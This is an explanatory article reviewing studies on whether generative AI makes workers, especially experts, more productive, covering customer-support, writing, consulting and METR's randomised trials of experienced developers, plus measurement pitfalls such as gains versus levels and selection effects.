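# Does AI Make Experts More Productive? The Evidence, the Role of Expert Judgement and the Effect on Jobs

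## What it means for AI to raise an expert's productivity

Generative AI is software that produces text, program code or images in response to a written request. The most important kind for professional work is the large language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text. ChatGPT, Claude and the programming assistant GitHub Copilot all use large language models. Such tools have spread through many professions since 2022. Economists and computer scientists have tried to measure how much more people get done with them, but their results conflict, especially for skilled people.

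*Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support agents while their employer introduced an AI assistant in stages. Agents with the assistant resolved 15 per cent more issues per hour on average. Newer and less skilled agents gained most, becoming both faster and better, while the most experienced and most skilled became slightly faster and slightly worse. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial, an experiment in which chance decides who, or which task, gets the AI. Experienced programmers took 19 per cent longer to complete tasks when they could use AI. *Who is using AI to code?* (Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues, 2026) examined the public code of about 100,000 American programmers and found the opposite pattern to the customer-support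 study. Using AI at the average American rate of late 2024 was associated with a 6.2 per cent rise in contributions from senior programmers, but the researchers detected no effect for those early in their careers.

These findings can all be true. In *The Rise of AI-Native Software Engineering*, Alenezi (2026) reviewed 48 studies and concluded that the size and even the direction of the effect depend on the worker's expertise, the novelty of the task and the maturity of the code. The findings also conflict partly because the studies use "productivity", "expert" and "helps most" in different senses.

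### Speed, quality and value

A country's labour productivity usually means its gross domestic product per hour worked, according to *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), an American research organisation. For a single worker, it means output per hour at a given quality. Output is hard to count. Becker and colleagues point out that an AI tool may write longer code that does the same job, and that programmers may split one piece of work into several submissions, so lines of code and numbers of submissions can rise without any increase in useful work. The 6.2 per cent figure in the study by Daniotti and colleagues is based on a count of commits, the batches of changes that programmers save to a project, and the study leaves the quality of the code to later research.

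An invented example shows how much the measures can differ. An analyst writes ten reports a week, which is all the firm needs. A sound report is worth $500, while a faulty one is worth nothing and costs $300 to correct. With AI, the analyst can finish a report in half the time and write twenty a week, but checks less carefully, and one report in five is faulty. The ten extra reports answer questions that nobody would have spent four hours on before, and a sound one is worth only $100. Alternatively, the analyst can still write ten reports and spend the time saved on checking.

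| | Without AI | With AI, used for speed | With AI, used for quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hours per report | 4 | 2 | 4 |
| Reports in a 40-hour week | 10 | 20 | 10 |
| Sound reports | 9 | 16 | 10 |
| Faulty reports | 1 | 4 | 0 |
| Value of the week's work | $4,200 | $3,600 | $5,000 |

The speed gain is how much less time a given task takes with AI. The value gain is how much more useful work a person delivers after both the tasks and the priorities have changed. AI can improve one without improving the other. An analyst who uses it for speed produces twice as many reports and 78 per cent more sound ones, but the week's work is worth 14 per cent less. If the analyst uses it for quality instead, the work is worth 19 per cent more, even though AI saves no time.

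*Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 open-source projects (projects whose code anyone may read and reuse) that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with 1,380 similar projects that had not. In the first month, the adopters added three to five times as many lines of code as they otherwise would have, but this increase disappeared after two months. Warnings from automatic code checkers rose by 30 per cent and code complexity by 41 per cent, and both remained higher. The researchers estimated that these accumulated problems slowed later work.

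### Who counts as an expert

Task expertise is knowledge of the particular job in hand. It differs from job title, seniority and general ability, and the same person can have a lot of it for one task and almost none for the next. *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), a study by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gives two examples. A senior engineer asking a first question about Rust, a programming language, is a beginner in Rust. An accountant who has never worked in the language Python is still the expert on a Python bookkeeping script if they can spell out the rules it has to follow and notice when it gets an unusual month-end case wrong.

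Most studies use a stand-in for task expertise. Brynjolfsson and colleagues used customer support agents' experience and measured skill. Daniotti and colleagues used the number of years since a programmer became active on GitHub, a website that hosts much of the world's open-source code. Becker and colleagues had the closest measure, since their programmers had worked on the projects in the trial for five years on average.

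A programmer with ten years on GitHub may be using an unfamiliar library (a package of ready-made code) for the first time. Daniotti and colleagues found that senior programmers were the ones who branched out into new libraries with AI, so some of their gain may have come from tasks where they had little expertise. The programmers whom AI slowed down, by contrast, were doing work they knew well.

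Skill with AI is also distinct from knowledge of a subject. Anand and Idan (2026), in *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, had people teach themselves a technical subject, some with a language model and some with traditional materials. The ability to draw out the model's answers, filter them and verify them predicted who gained from using it, while prior knowledge and university grades did not. People who lacked this ability gained little or even lost. All the participants were learners, so the experiment could hardly show what deep knowledge of a subject adds, but it does show that two people who know equally little can get very different results from the same tool.

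### Gain and level

Suppose an insurance company employs a newcomer and a veteran to settle claims. The newcomer correctly settles three claims an hour alone and six with AI. The veteran settles eight alone and nine with AI. A worker's level is how well they perform with AI, so the veteran's level is higher, at nine claims an hour compared with six. The gain is how much AI changes that performance, which is three more claims an hour for the newcomer and one more for the veteran.

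The company's records from before and after the AI arrived would suggest that it helped the newcomer more than the veteran. A visitor who saw the office only afterwards might conclude that AI rewards expertise, because the veteran would be settling 50% more claims than the newcomer. Their current levels of output are useful for deciding who should handle the difficult claims, but a manager with only one AI licence to give out needs to know who would gain more from it.

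In an experiment in Argentina, the group that gained less from AI still performed better with it. Cruces, Fernández Meijide and colleagues (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, gave 1,174 adults a business problem to diagnose from several documents and randomly chose who had an AI assistant. AI raised the scores of less educated participants by 1.242 standard deviations (a unit based on how widely scores normally spread) and those of more educated participants by 0.834. With AI, the more educated group's lead shrank from 0.548 to 0.139. Education is a poor stand-in for task expertise here, because the researchers designed the problem to need no specialist knowledge.

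Economists call it a levelling effect when AI helps weaker or newer workers most, which narrows the gap between them and the best workers. They call it an amplifying effect when AI helps stronger or more expert workers most, which widens the gap. If the veteran had gone from eight claims to fourteen while the newcomer went from three to six, the gap would have grown from five claims to eight, an amplifying effect. The finding that experts do best with AI is compatible with either effect, because it compares how well people perform with AI and not how much they improve. In Anthropic's records, for example, people whose messages suggested expertise reached a verified success (such as passing tests or finished code saved to the project) about twice as often as novices. The records don't include how the same people would have done without Claude, so we can't tell from them who gained more.

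Whether AI appears to level performance can also depend on whether gains are measured in percentages or absolute numbers. If a newcomer goes from two claims to three and a veteran from ten to twelve, the newcomer has gained 50 per cent and the veteran only 20, but the veteran's lead has grown from eight claims to nine. A result given in percentages can therefore look like levelling even when the gap in output, and perhaps in pay, is growing.

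*Verified, not generated* (2026), a paper about AI study materials, sorts the earlier results and finds that AI narrowed the gap between weaker and stronger users where it supplied expertise that the weaker users lacked, or worked on tasks that it did reliably well. The gap widened, or users were harmed, where they had to decide for themselves what to accept from the AI. For example, small-business owners in Kenya received open-ended advice from an AI assistant, and according to Cruces and colleagues, the stronger businesses gained from it while the weaker ones lost. *Verified, not generated* identified this pattern after the results were known, so the pattern is a hypothesis that fits a handful of studies.

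### The kinds of evidence and their weak points

Randomised trials give the clearest measure of productivity gains, but they depend on people being willing to work without AI when randomly assigned to do so. When METR (2026), the research organisation behind the slowdown trial, tried to repeat it with newer tools, 30 to 50 per cent of the programmers said they were keeping some tasks out of the study because they did not want to do them without AI. This selection effect, a distortion that arises when the people or tasks in a study differ from those left out, probably hid some of the largest gains.

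Usage records, which log what people do with an AI tool, cover enormous numbers of real tasks but miss any work done outside the conversation. *Estimating AI productivity gains from Claude conversations*, from Anthropic, could not count the time people spent elsewhere checking Claude's work. Surveys are inexpensive and can reach almost any profession, but people are bad at judging their own gains. The programmers in the slowdown trial, for example, believed afterwards that AI had made them faster. Survey results also depend on who answers, and when METR (2026) asked technical workers about both speed and value, only about 2 per cent of the people it emailed replied. First-hand accounts contain details about the work that datasets lack, though people with a striking success or failure are more likely to write one. Employment statistics cover whole economies, but many things besides AI affect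 them, and according to the NBER article, the effects of AI may take longer to appear there than in laboratories and firms.

Some of the best-known studies fall between these kinds. The support-desk study used a company's staged introduction of the tool, and Daniotti and colleagues compared each programmer's output from one quarter to the next. Such comparisons remove fixed differences between people, but they cannot fully rule out that programmers use AI more in quarters when they have a lot of code to write anyway, which would make AI's effect look larger than it is.

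### Generations of tools

From 2022 to 2024, most research dealt with code completion and chat. A completion tool suggests the next line or function while a programmer types. A chatbot answers questions, and the user transfers the answers to their work. People supervised the AI's contribution piece by piece with both tools, as He and colleagues observe. Coding agents came into practical use in the first half of 2025. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes, Matricon and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a language model that uses tools in a loop to pursue a goal. Given a single instruction, an agent can search a project, edit many files, run the tests and use the error messages to try again. The paper estimates that 22 to 29 per cent of 128,018 sampled GitHub projects had adopted agents by February 2026.

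The shift from completion tools to agents changes what a worker does all day, and therefore how productivity measurements should be interpreted. In the best-known early trial, *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), programmers wrote a small web server in JavaScript, and those with Copilot finished 55.8 per cent faster, according to Alenezi's review. That result, from a short, self-contained exercise using code suggestions, is weak evidence of how agents affect someone who hands over a whole feature and then has to review changes across dozens of files. Experience with the older tools may not carry over either. *Code with Me or for Me?* (2025) recruited people who knew completion tools well but were new to agents. Agents made them more productive, but they reported difficulty understanding what the agents had produced.

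A study's publication date is a poor guide to which generation of AI tool it tested. Brynjolfsson and colleagues had a first draft in April 2023, two years before a journal published the study. The data on programmers published in *Science* in 2026 end in 2024. Cruces and colleagues ran their experiment in autumn 2025, when agents were already spreading quickly, but they tested a chatbot. The slowdown trial used tools from February to June 2025, and METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up more by early 2026.

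## Why beginners gained most in the first experiments

The first large studies of generative AI at work covered customer support, professional writing, programming and management consulting. In all of them, weaker or newer workers gained more than their stronger colleagues. The usual explanation is that AI supplies knowledge that good workers already have, so it helps newcomers with things they could not otherwise do but gives veterans suggestions close to what they would have done anyway.

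Some of that knowledge is codified, or written down in textbooks, manuals or other documents. The rest is tacit, which means people gain it by practice and find it hard to put into words. An experienced support agent, for instance, may sense that a customer has described the wrong fault. Traditional software could do little with tacit knowledge because it follows rules that a programmer has spelled out. A language model learns from examples, so it can pick up habits that nobody has turned into rules.

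### How AI passes on what good workers know

The agents in the customer-support study used chat to answer technical questions from small American businesses that ran their employer's software. A chat lasted about 40 minutes, much of it spent finding out what was wrong. The AI assistant's developer took a GPT model, the kind of language model behind ChatGPT, and trained it further on past chats, which were labeled with whether the agent had solved the problem, how long it had taken, and whether the employer rated that agent as a top performer. The best agents often asked more questions before settling on a diagnosis, which took longer at first but kept them from solving the wrong problem. The model learned from such examples which replies tended to lead to a solution. During a live chat, it suggested replies and links to technical documents, which the agent could use, edit or ignore.

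Brynjolfsson and colleagues ranked the agents by their speed, success rate and customer ratings before the assistant was introduced. With it, the weakest fifth resolved 36 per cent more issues an hour, while the strongest fifth resolved no more than before. Experience made a similar difference among agents of similar skill. Those in their first month resolved 0.7 more issues an hour, a large gain when the average agent had been resolving about two, while those with more than a year in the job showed no gain. New agents with the assistant went from 1.8 issues an hour to about 2.5 in two months, compared with eight to ten months for those without it.

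Agents who followed the assistant's suggestions more closely gained more, as we would expect if it was passing on good practice. Productivity rose by about 10 per cent among those who followed the fewest suggestions and by close to 25 per cent among those who followed the most, though agents who chose to follow more suggestions may have differed in other ways. Weaker agents also began to write more like stronger ones. The similarity between the two groups' messages rose from 0.55 to 0.61, on a scale where 1 means identical in meaning.

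The time saved also depended on how familiar the problem was. Chats became 15 per cent shorter for the problems an agent had met least often, and 10 per cent shorter for those the agent knew best. Across the whole company, the assistant saved the most time on moderately rare problems. Agents already knew how to deal with common ones, such as a lost password, and the model had seen few examples of the rarest. The gain therefore depended on how much more the AI knew than the worker did, not on the AI's ability alone.

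Output rose in every skill group, which is hard to explain by the tendency of weak performers to improve after a bad spell and strong ones to slip back. A small randomised pilot, in which only 22 agents had the assistant, also found an effect of similar size.

The strongest agents handled slightly more chats an hour, but they solved a slightly smaller share of problems and their customers were a little less satisfied. Brynjolfsson and colleagues think the assistant's suggestions may have distracted these agents, or that they may have accepted an adequate reply when they could have written a better one. These agents also followed the suggestions more over time. This could become a problem for the employer, because later versions of the assistant are trained on the best agents' chats. The researchers found no decline in the assistant's usefulness during the study. *Generative AI in Action*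 (2026), a field experiment in customer service at Alibaba, the Chinese online retailer, also found signs that AI can disrupt the way top agents work.

### Levelling without learning

AI can also narrow the gap by doing the work for everyone. For *Experimental Evidence on the Productivity Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Noy and Zhang recruited 453 college-educated professionals in early 2023, including marketers, grant writers, data analysts and managers. Each wrote two 20- to 30-minute pieces typical of their occupation, such as a press release or a delicate email. After the first, a randomly chosen half signed up for ChatGPT and could use it for the second. Experienced people from the same occupations graded the writing from 1 to 7 without knowing who had used AI. ChatGPT cut the average time by 40 per cent and raised quality by 18 per cent.

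Among people without ChatGPT, those who wrote a good first piece tended to write a good second one. The correlation between their two grades was 0.41, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. Among people offered ChatGPT, it was only 0.14. In this group, writers with a low first grade gained one to two points, and writers with a high first grade kept theirs. The gap in quality narrowed, but the gap in speed did not, since both saved about ten minutes.

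Most participants handed in ChatGPT's text with little or no editing. A third said they had not edited it at all, and those who did edit spent about three minutes doing so. People who edited for longer did not get better grades, and the work participants produced with ChatGPT scored no higher than text the researchers had taken straight from it.

When people hand in the AI's work unchanged, the levelling effect follows from arithmetic. Suppose the AI's text earns a grade of *a*, and a writer working alone would earn *s*. The writer gains *a* − *s*, so the gain falls by one point for each extra point they would have earned alone. If *a* is 5, a writer who would have earned 3 gains two points, and one who would have earned 5 gains nothing. A writer who would have earned 6 loses a point, unless they notice that their own version would be better. The gap in grades disappears even though the writers'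 own skills haven't changed.

Part of the pattern may also come from a ceiling effect, in which the grading scale leaves people near the top little room to show improvement. A writer who earned 6 out of 7 on the first piece can gain at most one point on the second, however much the AI helps, while a writer who earned 3 can gain four.

A count of finished work has no such upper limit. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) counts pull requests, which are batches of code that programmers submit for colleagues to review and add to a project. It analyses randomised trials of GitHub Copilot with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and an unnamed electronics manufacturer. The companies designed and ran the trials, according to MIT Sloan, the business school where one of the researchers works. The trials took place in 2022 and 2023, when Copilot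 was a code-completion tool. Developers who took it up completed 26 per cent more pull requests a week, and less experienced developers gained more.

The headline figure has a standard error of 10.3 points, so the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from 6 to 46 per cent. Estimates for the three companies ranged from 18 to 54 per cent, and only Microsoft's was statistically distinguishable from zero. Only Microsoft supplied data on seniority and length of service, so the finding about junior developers comes from a single company, and Cui and colleagues call it suggestive.

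Newer staff at Microsoft were also more willing to try the tool. By the end of the study, 82 per cent had used it, compared with 72 per cent of longer-serving staff. The evidence on quality was mixed. Reviewers at Microsoft approved a larger share of submissions from developers with Copilot, but at Accenture the share of builds (attempts to turn the code into a working program) that succeeded fell by 17 per cent.

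### The jagged frontier

If the gain depends on the difference between the AI's work and the worker's own, it should become a loss on tasks the AI does badly. Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues, in *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, tested for both the gain and the loss with 758 consultants at Boston Consulting Group, which also employed three of the nine authors. The working paper appeared in September 2023 and a journal published it in March 2026, according to *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), from Harvard's Digital Data Design Institute.

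The frontier in the title is the boundary between tasks that AI does well and tasks that it does badly. It is jagged because two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant can lie on opposite sides of it. A worker therefore can't tell from how hard a task looks whether AI will help with it, and the AI's answers may be just as fluent on both sides.

All the consultants first did a task without AI, which measured their skill. The researchers then randomly assigned them to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 and a short introduction to writing good instructions for it. One group of consultants did 18 tasks that the researchers expected GPT-4 to handle well. The tasks covered developing a new shoe for a neglected market, from the first ideas to the press release. Those with AI completed 12.2 per cent more tasks than those without, worked 25.1 per cent faster and produced work of over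 40 per cent higher quality.

Consultants who had done worse on the initial task improved by about 43 per cent, and those who had done better improved by 17 per cent. The gap between the two groups almost certainly shrank in absolute terms too, although percentages can exaggerate how much it narrowed. It would have grown only if the stronger half had started with scores more than two and a half times those of the weaker half, which is unlikely among consultants at one selective firm.

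The other consultants worked on a problem that the researchers had chosen because it was beyond GPT-4's abilities. They had to advise a company on which of its brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet of sales figures and notes from staff interviews. The figures looked complete, but details in the interviews changed the answer. About 84 per cent of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with 70 per cent of those given AI without the introduction and 60 per cent of those given both. Graders rated the recommendations written with AI as better argued, even when they were wrong.

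The same kind of worker, using the same model, did much better on one job and much worse on another. Dell'Acqua and colleagues picked the brand problem to be one that GPT-4 would get wrong, so the experiment can't show how often consultants meet such problems in ordinary work. It also tested a 2023 model. Later models can do many things that GPT-4 could not, so the tasks where AI helps or hurts have changed.

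### How far the gap narrows between education levels

Employers screen out many of the differences between people when they hire. The support agents, developers and consultants had all been through that screening, and the professional writers all had a college education. Cruces and colleagues designed their Argentine experiment to include a wider range of people, from those with only a high school diploma to those with postgraduate degrees. Participants received an email from a fictional boss about a problem at a business, such as a cafeteria, and had to diagnose the problem and propose a remedy. The AI assistant, which used OpenAI's GPT-4.1, closed about three-quarters of the performance gap between the less educated and more educated groups. Less educated people with AI also did far better than more educated people without it.

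The ceiling effect explains little of this. Among participants using AI, only about 13 per cent of the less educated and 21 per cent of the more educated scored between 9.75 and 10 out of 10. Most people in both groups could have scored higher, although the limit may have slightly reduced the more educated group's gain.

Records of the conversations suggest why the gap did not close completely. Both groups sent about three messages and asked for help with about 61 per cent of the parts of the task. But the more educated participants gave the AI more detailed guidance on how to think the problem through, and their opening requests were more often highly specific. They were also 10 percentage points less likely to copy the AI's text into their answer unchanged, and more likely to combine it with their own writing.

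This explanation is tentative, because the researchers did not randomly assign how people used the assistant. The remaining gap of 0.139 standard deviations was also too small to distinguish from zero. Another AI model, GPT-5-mini, scored the answers, though two economics students who graded a tenth of them by hand largely agreed with its scores.

### What workers keep when the AI is gone

Cruces and colleagues then took the assistant away and immediately asked everyone about the business problem they had just worked on. Less educated people who had used AI scored 0.171 standard deviations higher than similar people who had not, far less than the 1.242 they had gained on the task itself. More educated people showed no clear benefit. The gap between the education groups was 0.200 standard deviations among people who had been offered AI and 0.300 among those who had not, but the difference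 between these two gaps could easily be due to chance. Most of the levelling therefore disappeared once the assistant was removed.

Among people who had asked the AI for help with most of the task, quick and slow workers handed in equally good answers. When they then worked without it, the slow workers scored 0.732 standard deviations above a comparison group who had used little help and spent little time, while the quick workers scored only 0.065 above it. The slow workers may have learned more because they studied the AI's answers, or they may have been more conscientious to begin with.

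In customer support, the assistant occasionally crashed, which let Brynjolfsson and colleagues see how agents managed without it. During a crash, agents who had used it for a month handled chats about as quickly as they had before getting it. Those who had used it for three months were faster than before. The improvement appeared among agents who had followed the suggestions closely from the start, but not among those who had often ignored them. Crashes were rare, so these estimates are rough, but they suggest that some agents learned from the assistant. Neither study followed people long enough to show whether years of relying on AI weaken their skill.

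### What short tasks leave out

The early experiments mostly gave AI work that suited it. The writing tasks could be explained in a short request and didn't require precise facts or knowledge of a particular company. Two weeks after the experiment, about a third of the participants who weren't using ChatGPT in their jobs said it was no use there, mostly because it didn't know enough about their customers or products. In MIT Economics' *Study finds ChatGPT boosts worker productivity for some writing tasks*, Noy expects a smaller speed gain in real work, because people have to check facts and write instructions.

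The support agents also had some protection against bad advice. Their assistant made no suggestion when it had too little training data for a situation, and in normal operation 30 to 40 per cent of chats received no suggestions. Newcomers were therefore less likely to see a confident but wrong answer than users of a general chatbot, which usually tries to answer any question. This favoured beginners, so the results may not apply to jobs where workers have to recognise for themselves when the AI is likely to be wrong.

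Even on short tasks, AI doesn't always help weaker performers most. Cruces and colleagues cite a study of a university debating competition in which the more able participants gained more from AI, apparently because they were better at getting useful material from it.

Another limitation is that the experiments measured quality before some faults could appear. The people who graded the press releases and emails did not check facts, so an invented claim could have earned full marks. At Alibaba, AI shortened chats and raised customer ratings, but *Generative AI in Action* detected no fall in the number of customers who had to get in touch again. The Copilot trials ran for two to eight months and measured quality by whether the code built and what reviewers thought of it, but not by the faults that users found later. In a long project, a poor decision in the first week may cause trouble only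 months later, often for a colleague who has to repair it, and the gains measured for beginners do not account for that repair work.

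## Why experienced programmers were slower with AI in early 2025, and what later trials found

A programmer who uses AI has to write the request, wait for the result, read it and fix any mistakes. If the result is useless, the programmer still has to do the task by hand. AI saves time only if all this takes less time than the programmer would have needed alone.

Suppose a programmer spends *a* minutes asking AI for code, waiting for it and reading it. With probability *p*, the programmer keeps the result and spends *r* minutes repairing it. Otherwise, the programmer discards it and does the task by hand in *u* minutes. The average time with AI is then *a* + *pr* + (1 − *p*)*u*, so AI saves time on average only if *u* is greater than *a*/*p* + *r*.

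If *a* and *r* are both ten minutes and the programmer keeps half of the results, AI saves time on tasks that would take more than 30 minutes by hand. On average, a newcomer who would need 90 minutes alone finishes in 60 with AI, while an expert who would need 20 takes 25. The AI's output is equally good for both, but the expert has less time to save. In practice, the newcomer may also read more slowly or miss faults that the expert would catch.

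AI therefore has to perform well to help an expert working on familiar code. If the project is old and has strict standards, the expert may also reject more of the AI's work and spend longer repairing the rest. METR's 2025 trial tested AI under these conditions.

### The trial of early 2025

Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. The developers typically had over a decade of experience and had each made about 1,500 commits to the project they worked on in the trial. On average, the projects were ten years old and contained 1.1 million lines of code.

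Each developer listed real tasks they wanted to do anyway, such as fixing a bug or adding a feature, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI for each task. Because the developers had defined the tasks before the coin flip, they could not make AI look productive by splitting AI-assisted work into smaller tasks. On AI tasks, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models for programming at the time. On the other tasks, they could not use generative AI.

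The developers recorded their screens and reported the time they had actively spent on each task, including time spent on changes a reviewer asked for. They earned $150 an hour however much they finished, so their pay gave them no reason to rush.

The developers completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Tasks took 19 per cent longer with AI, with a confidence interval (the range of effects reasonably compatible with the data) from 2 to 39 per cent. At that rate, a developer would finish 16 per cent fewer tasks in the same number of hours. Three-quarters of the developers were slower with AI.

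The average times differed by even more, 34 per cent, but chance had made the AI tasks slightly harder. The researchers corrected for this with the equation

log *T* = *α* + *β* × AI + *δ* × log *F*

where *T* is the time a task took, AI is 1 if the developer could use it and 0 if not, and *F* is the developer's forecast of the time without AI. The change in time is *e*^*β* − 1, so a *β* of about 0.17 corresponds to the 19 per cent slowdown.

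### Felt speed and measured speed

Before starting, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24 per cent. After the trial, they believed it had cut it by 20 per cent. Outside experts' forecasts were further off, with 34 economists expecting an average cut of 39 per cent and 54 machine-learning specialists expecting 38 per cent. According to *Quantifying the Expectation-Realisation Gap for Agentic AI Systems* (2026), tasks took about 56 per cent longer than the developers had expected. If a task needed 100 minutes without AI, they expected it to take 76 minutes with AI, but it took 119.

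The developers were reasonably good at judging how long one task would take compared with another. The correlation between forecast and actual times was 0.64 for tasks with AI and 0.59 for tasks without. They were wrong about whether AI helped on average, but they had some sense of where it would help. On tasks where they expected AI to save at least a third of the time, it did not slow them down, and the slowdown grew as the expected saving shrank.

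Developers do each task only once, either with AI or without it, so they never see how long it would have taken the other way. AI may also make work feel quicker by making it easier. Some participants told Becker and colleagues that working with AI took less effort, although another noticed no difference. After the trial, 69 per cent kept using Cursor, which suggests that they valued something about it besides speed.

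The mistaken belief probably contributed to the slowdown. The developers were free to set AI aside whenever it slowed them down, which would have reduced the delay, but they didn't know that it was slowing them down. Mistaken beliefs may also have inflated the answers to METR's May 2026 survey, in which 349 technical workers reported that AI had made their work a median of 1.4 to 2 times as valuable.

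### Where the time went

The researchers watched a sample of the screen recordings and labelled what the developers were doing, to within about ten seconds. On tasks where they could use AI, developers spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up. They spent time writing requests to the AI, about 4 per cent of their time waiting for its output, and about 9 per cent reading and cleaning up that output. They were also idle slightly more often.

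The developers accepted fewer than 44 per cent of the AI's suggestions in Cursor. All said they had to change the AI's code, 56 per cent said they often had to make major changes, and three-quarters said they read every line. One developer spent at least an hour trying to solve a problem with AI before deleting the result and starting again by hand.

Becker and colleagues examined 20 possible explanations and found evidence for five, including over-optimism, unreliable output and the developers' familiarity with the work. Before the coin flip, the developers had rated their experience with each type of task. AI slowed them down more on the types they knew well and on tasks they could do from memory. One developer, using a feature of the version-control program Git for the first time, thought AI had saved three hours. Another, who looked after a specialised part of a project, said the AI agent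 could not possibly do better there. The comparison is rough because the researchers collected these ratings only for the second half of the tasks. It agrees, however, with the customer-support study, where AI saved support staff more time on problems they had met less often.

However, AI does not always save programmers much time on unfamiliar code. In a randomised trial by Anthropic, 52 software engineers learned a Python library that was new to them, and those with AI finished only marginally faster, PPC Land reported.

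The remaining two explanations concern the projects. Developers said that AI did worse in large, complicated codebases, where it sometimes made odd changes to code unrelated to the task. It also lacked their tacit knowledge. One developer knew that a particular line had to stay because older data depended on it, but found this kind of background very hard to explain to the model. In early tests on several of these projects, a Claude 3.7 Sonnet agent working without human help could often write the core of a solution. But it typically left out important documentation or tests, or broke the project's style rules, so a developer would have had to improve the code before a reviewer accepted it.

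For nine other explanations, the evidence was mixed or missing:

- **The experiment itself.** Some developers said that being in a trial had led them to overuse AI. But those who reported using it as they normally would were slowed down by a similar amount. The developers also chose the order of their tasks, and the researchers could not fully rule out that this affected the times.
- **The choice of tasks.** The researchers asked developers to break up work that would take more than two hours. Small, well-defined tasks may suit AI, but they also suit experts.
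- **More ambitious work.** Developers wrote 47 per cent more code relative to the forecast length of the task when they had AI, though this could be due to chance. Those who said that AI had led them to expand their tasks were slowed down less than the others, which counts against this explanation.
- **Worse first drafts.** Developers spent an average of 15 minutes on changes after review with AI and nine without it, a difference that could also be chance.
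- **Ease, waiting and technique.** Developers may have accepted slower work because it was easier. Waiting took little of their time. They might have got better results with more practice, or by having the AI make many attempts and choose the best.

The researchers found evidence against the last six possible causes. Developers who used similar editors with and without AI were still 24 per cent slower with it. Only three of 54 recordings of tasks without AI showed someone breaking the rules. Developers who finished every assigned task were 21 per cent slower with AI. The slowdown was almost the same when the researchers measured time from the screen recordings instead of the developers' own reports, and when they used other statistical methods. The developers had not been using outdated models either.

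### Objections to the trial

The study included only 16 programmers. Each completed about 15 tasks, which gives a fair comparison between their own work with and without AI, but a different 16 might have had a different average. The confidence interval treats the tasks as separate observations, so it does not fully account for this uncertainty. The programmers were also not a random sample, because the researchers recruited them through professional networks, online communities and direct approaches to active contributors.

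Another objection is that the developers didn't know the tools well enough. Nearly all had used language models before, but only 44 per cent had used Cursor. Becker and colleagues found a similar slowdown among those who had used Cursor before. Leaving out each developer's first eight AI tasks made little difference, and the slowdown did not shrink over the first 50 hours of using Cursor. The only developer with more than 50 hours' experience of Cursor was faster with AI. Becoming skilled with it might take longer than 50 hours, or this developer might have become slower at working without AI. With only one person, the result could also be chance.

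One participant, in *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study. Some thoughts*, found it plausible that AI had slowed developers down on a selected kind of task while they thought it was speeding them up. The participant worried more that readers would apply the result to other tasks and later tools. Becker and colleagues also do not claim that their developers represent most software work, and they think AI could greatly speed up work on small new projects or unfamiliar code.

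Earlier experiments with artificial programming tasks had found that AI made people 21 to 65 per cent faster. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI-assisted programming, observes that the measured effect is smaller in studies with broader populations and harder tasks. The studies with the largest gains generally used older models than the METR trial, so weaker tools cannot explain its worse result. The more likely reason is that the developers in the trial were doing difficult work they already knew how to do.

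### The follow-up trial

*We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes a larger trial that began in August 2025, when coding agents such as Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading. Ten developers from the first trial and 47 new ones worked on more than 800 tasks in 143 projects, some of them smaller and newer than those in the first trial.

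For the returning developers, tasks took 18 per cent less time with AI, with an interval from 38 per cent less to 9 per cent more. For the new developers, tasks took 4 per cent less time, with an interval from 15 per cent less to 9 per cent more. METR writes these results as −18% and −4%, where the negative sign means that the developers were faster. The phrase "a speedup of -18%" can easily be misread as a slowdown.

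Both intervals include zero, so the trial did not establish that AI made either group faster. *METR's developer productivity research* (2026), a blog post, corrects online claims that the trial had shown an 18 per cent productivity boost. The 18 per cent figure is the estimated cut in time for the returning developers, and it rests on only ten people. Even if it were exact, it would mean they could finish 22 per cent more tasks in the same hours, not 18 per cent more. Some of the new developers' projects were smaller and less mature, so we might have expected AI to help them more, but their estimated gain was smaller. The two intervals overlap so much that this difference may be due to chance.

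METR thinks AI was speeding developers up more by early 2026, but it bases this view mainly on what participants said in conversations. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

### How selection hides a gain

A trial can understate the time AI saves if developers keep out the tasks that suit AI best. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that would each take ten hours by hand. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 100 hours to 80, a saving of 20 per cent. If the developer keeps three of the four suitable tasks out of the trial, for fear of having to do them by hand, the remaining seven take 70 hours without AI and 65 with it. The measured saving is then about 7 per cent.

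One participant described avoiding tasks that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. The trial had several other problems, which do not all bias the estimate in the same direction.

| Problem in the follow-up trial | Likely effect on the measured speed gain |
|---|---|
| Developers who expect most from AI refuse to take part | Too small |
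| Developers hold back tasks they don't want to do by hand | Too small |
| Pay falls from $150 to $50 an hour, so more people refuse | Probably too small |
| Developers abandon some tasks when they can't use AI | Too small, if they abandon the slowest ones |
| Developers do other work while an agent runs | Unclear |
| Developers write more tests and documentation with AI | Too small, because the extra work takes time |
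| Developers accept worse code from AI | Too large |
| Developers with agents choose different kinds of task | Unclear |

When developers run agents in parallel, it is hard to define how long a task takes. Suppose an agent works on one task for 40 minutes while the developer works on another. Counting those 40 minutes towards the agent's task makes AI look slow, even though the developer was getting other work done. If we count only the minutes the developer spent on the agent's task, we leave out the time lost switching between tasks. A developer who runs several agents may get much more done in a day even if no single task finishes sooner.

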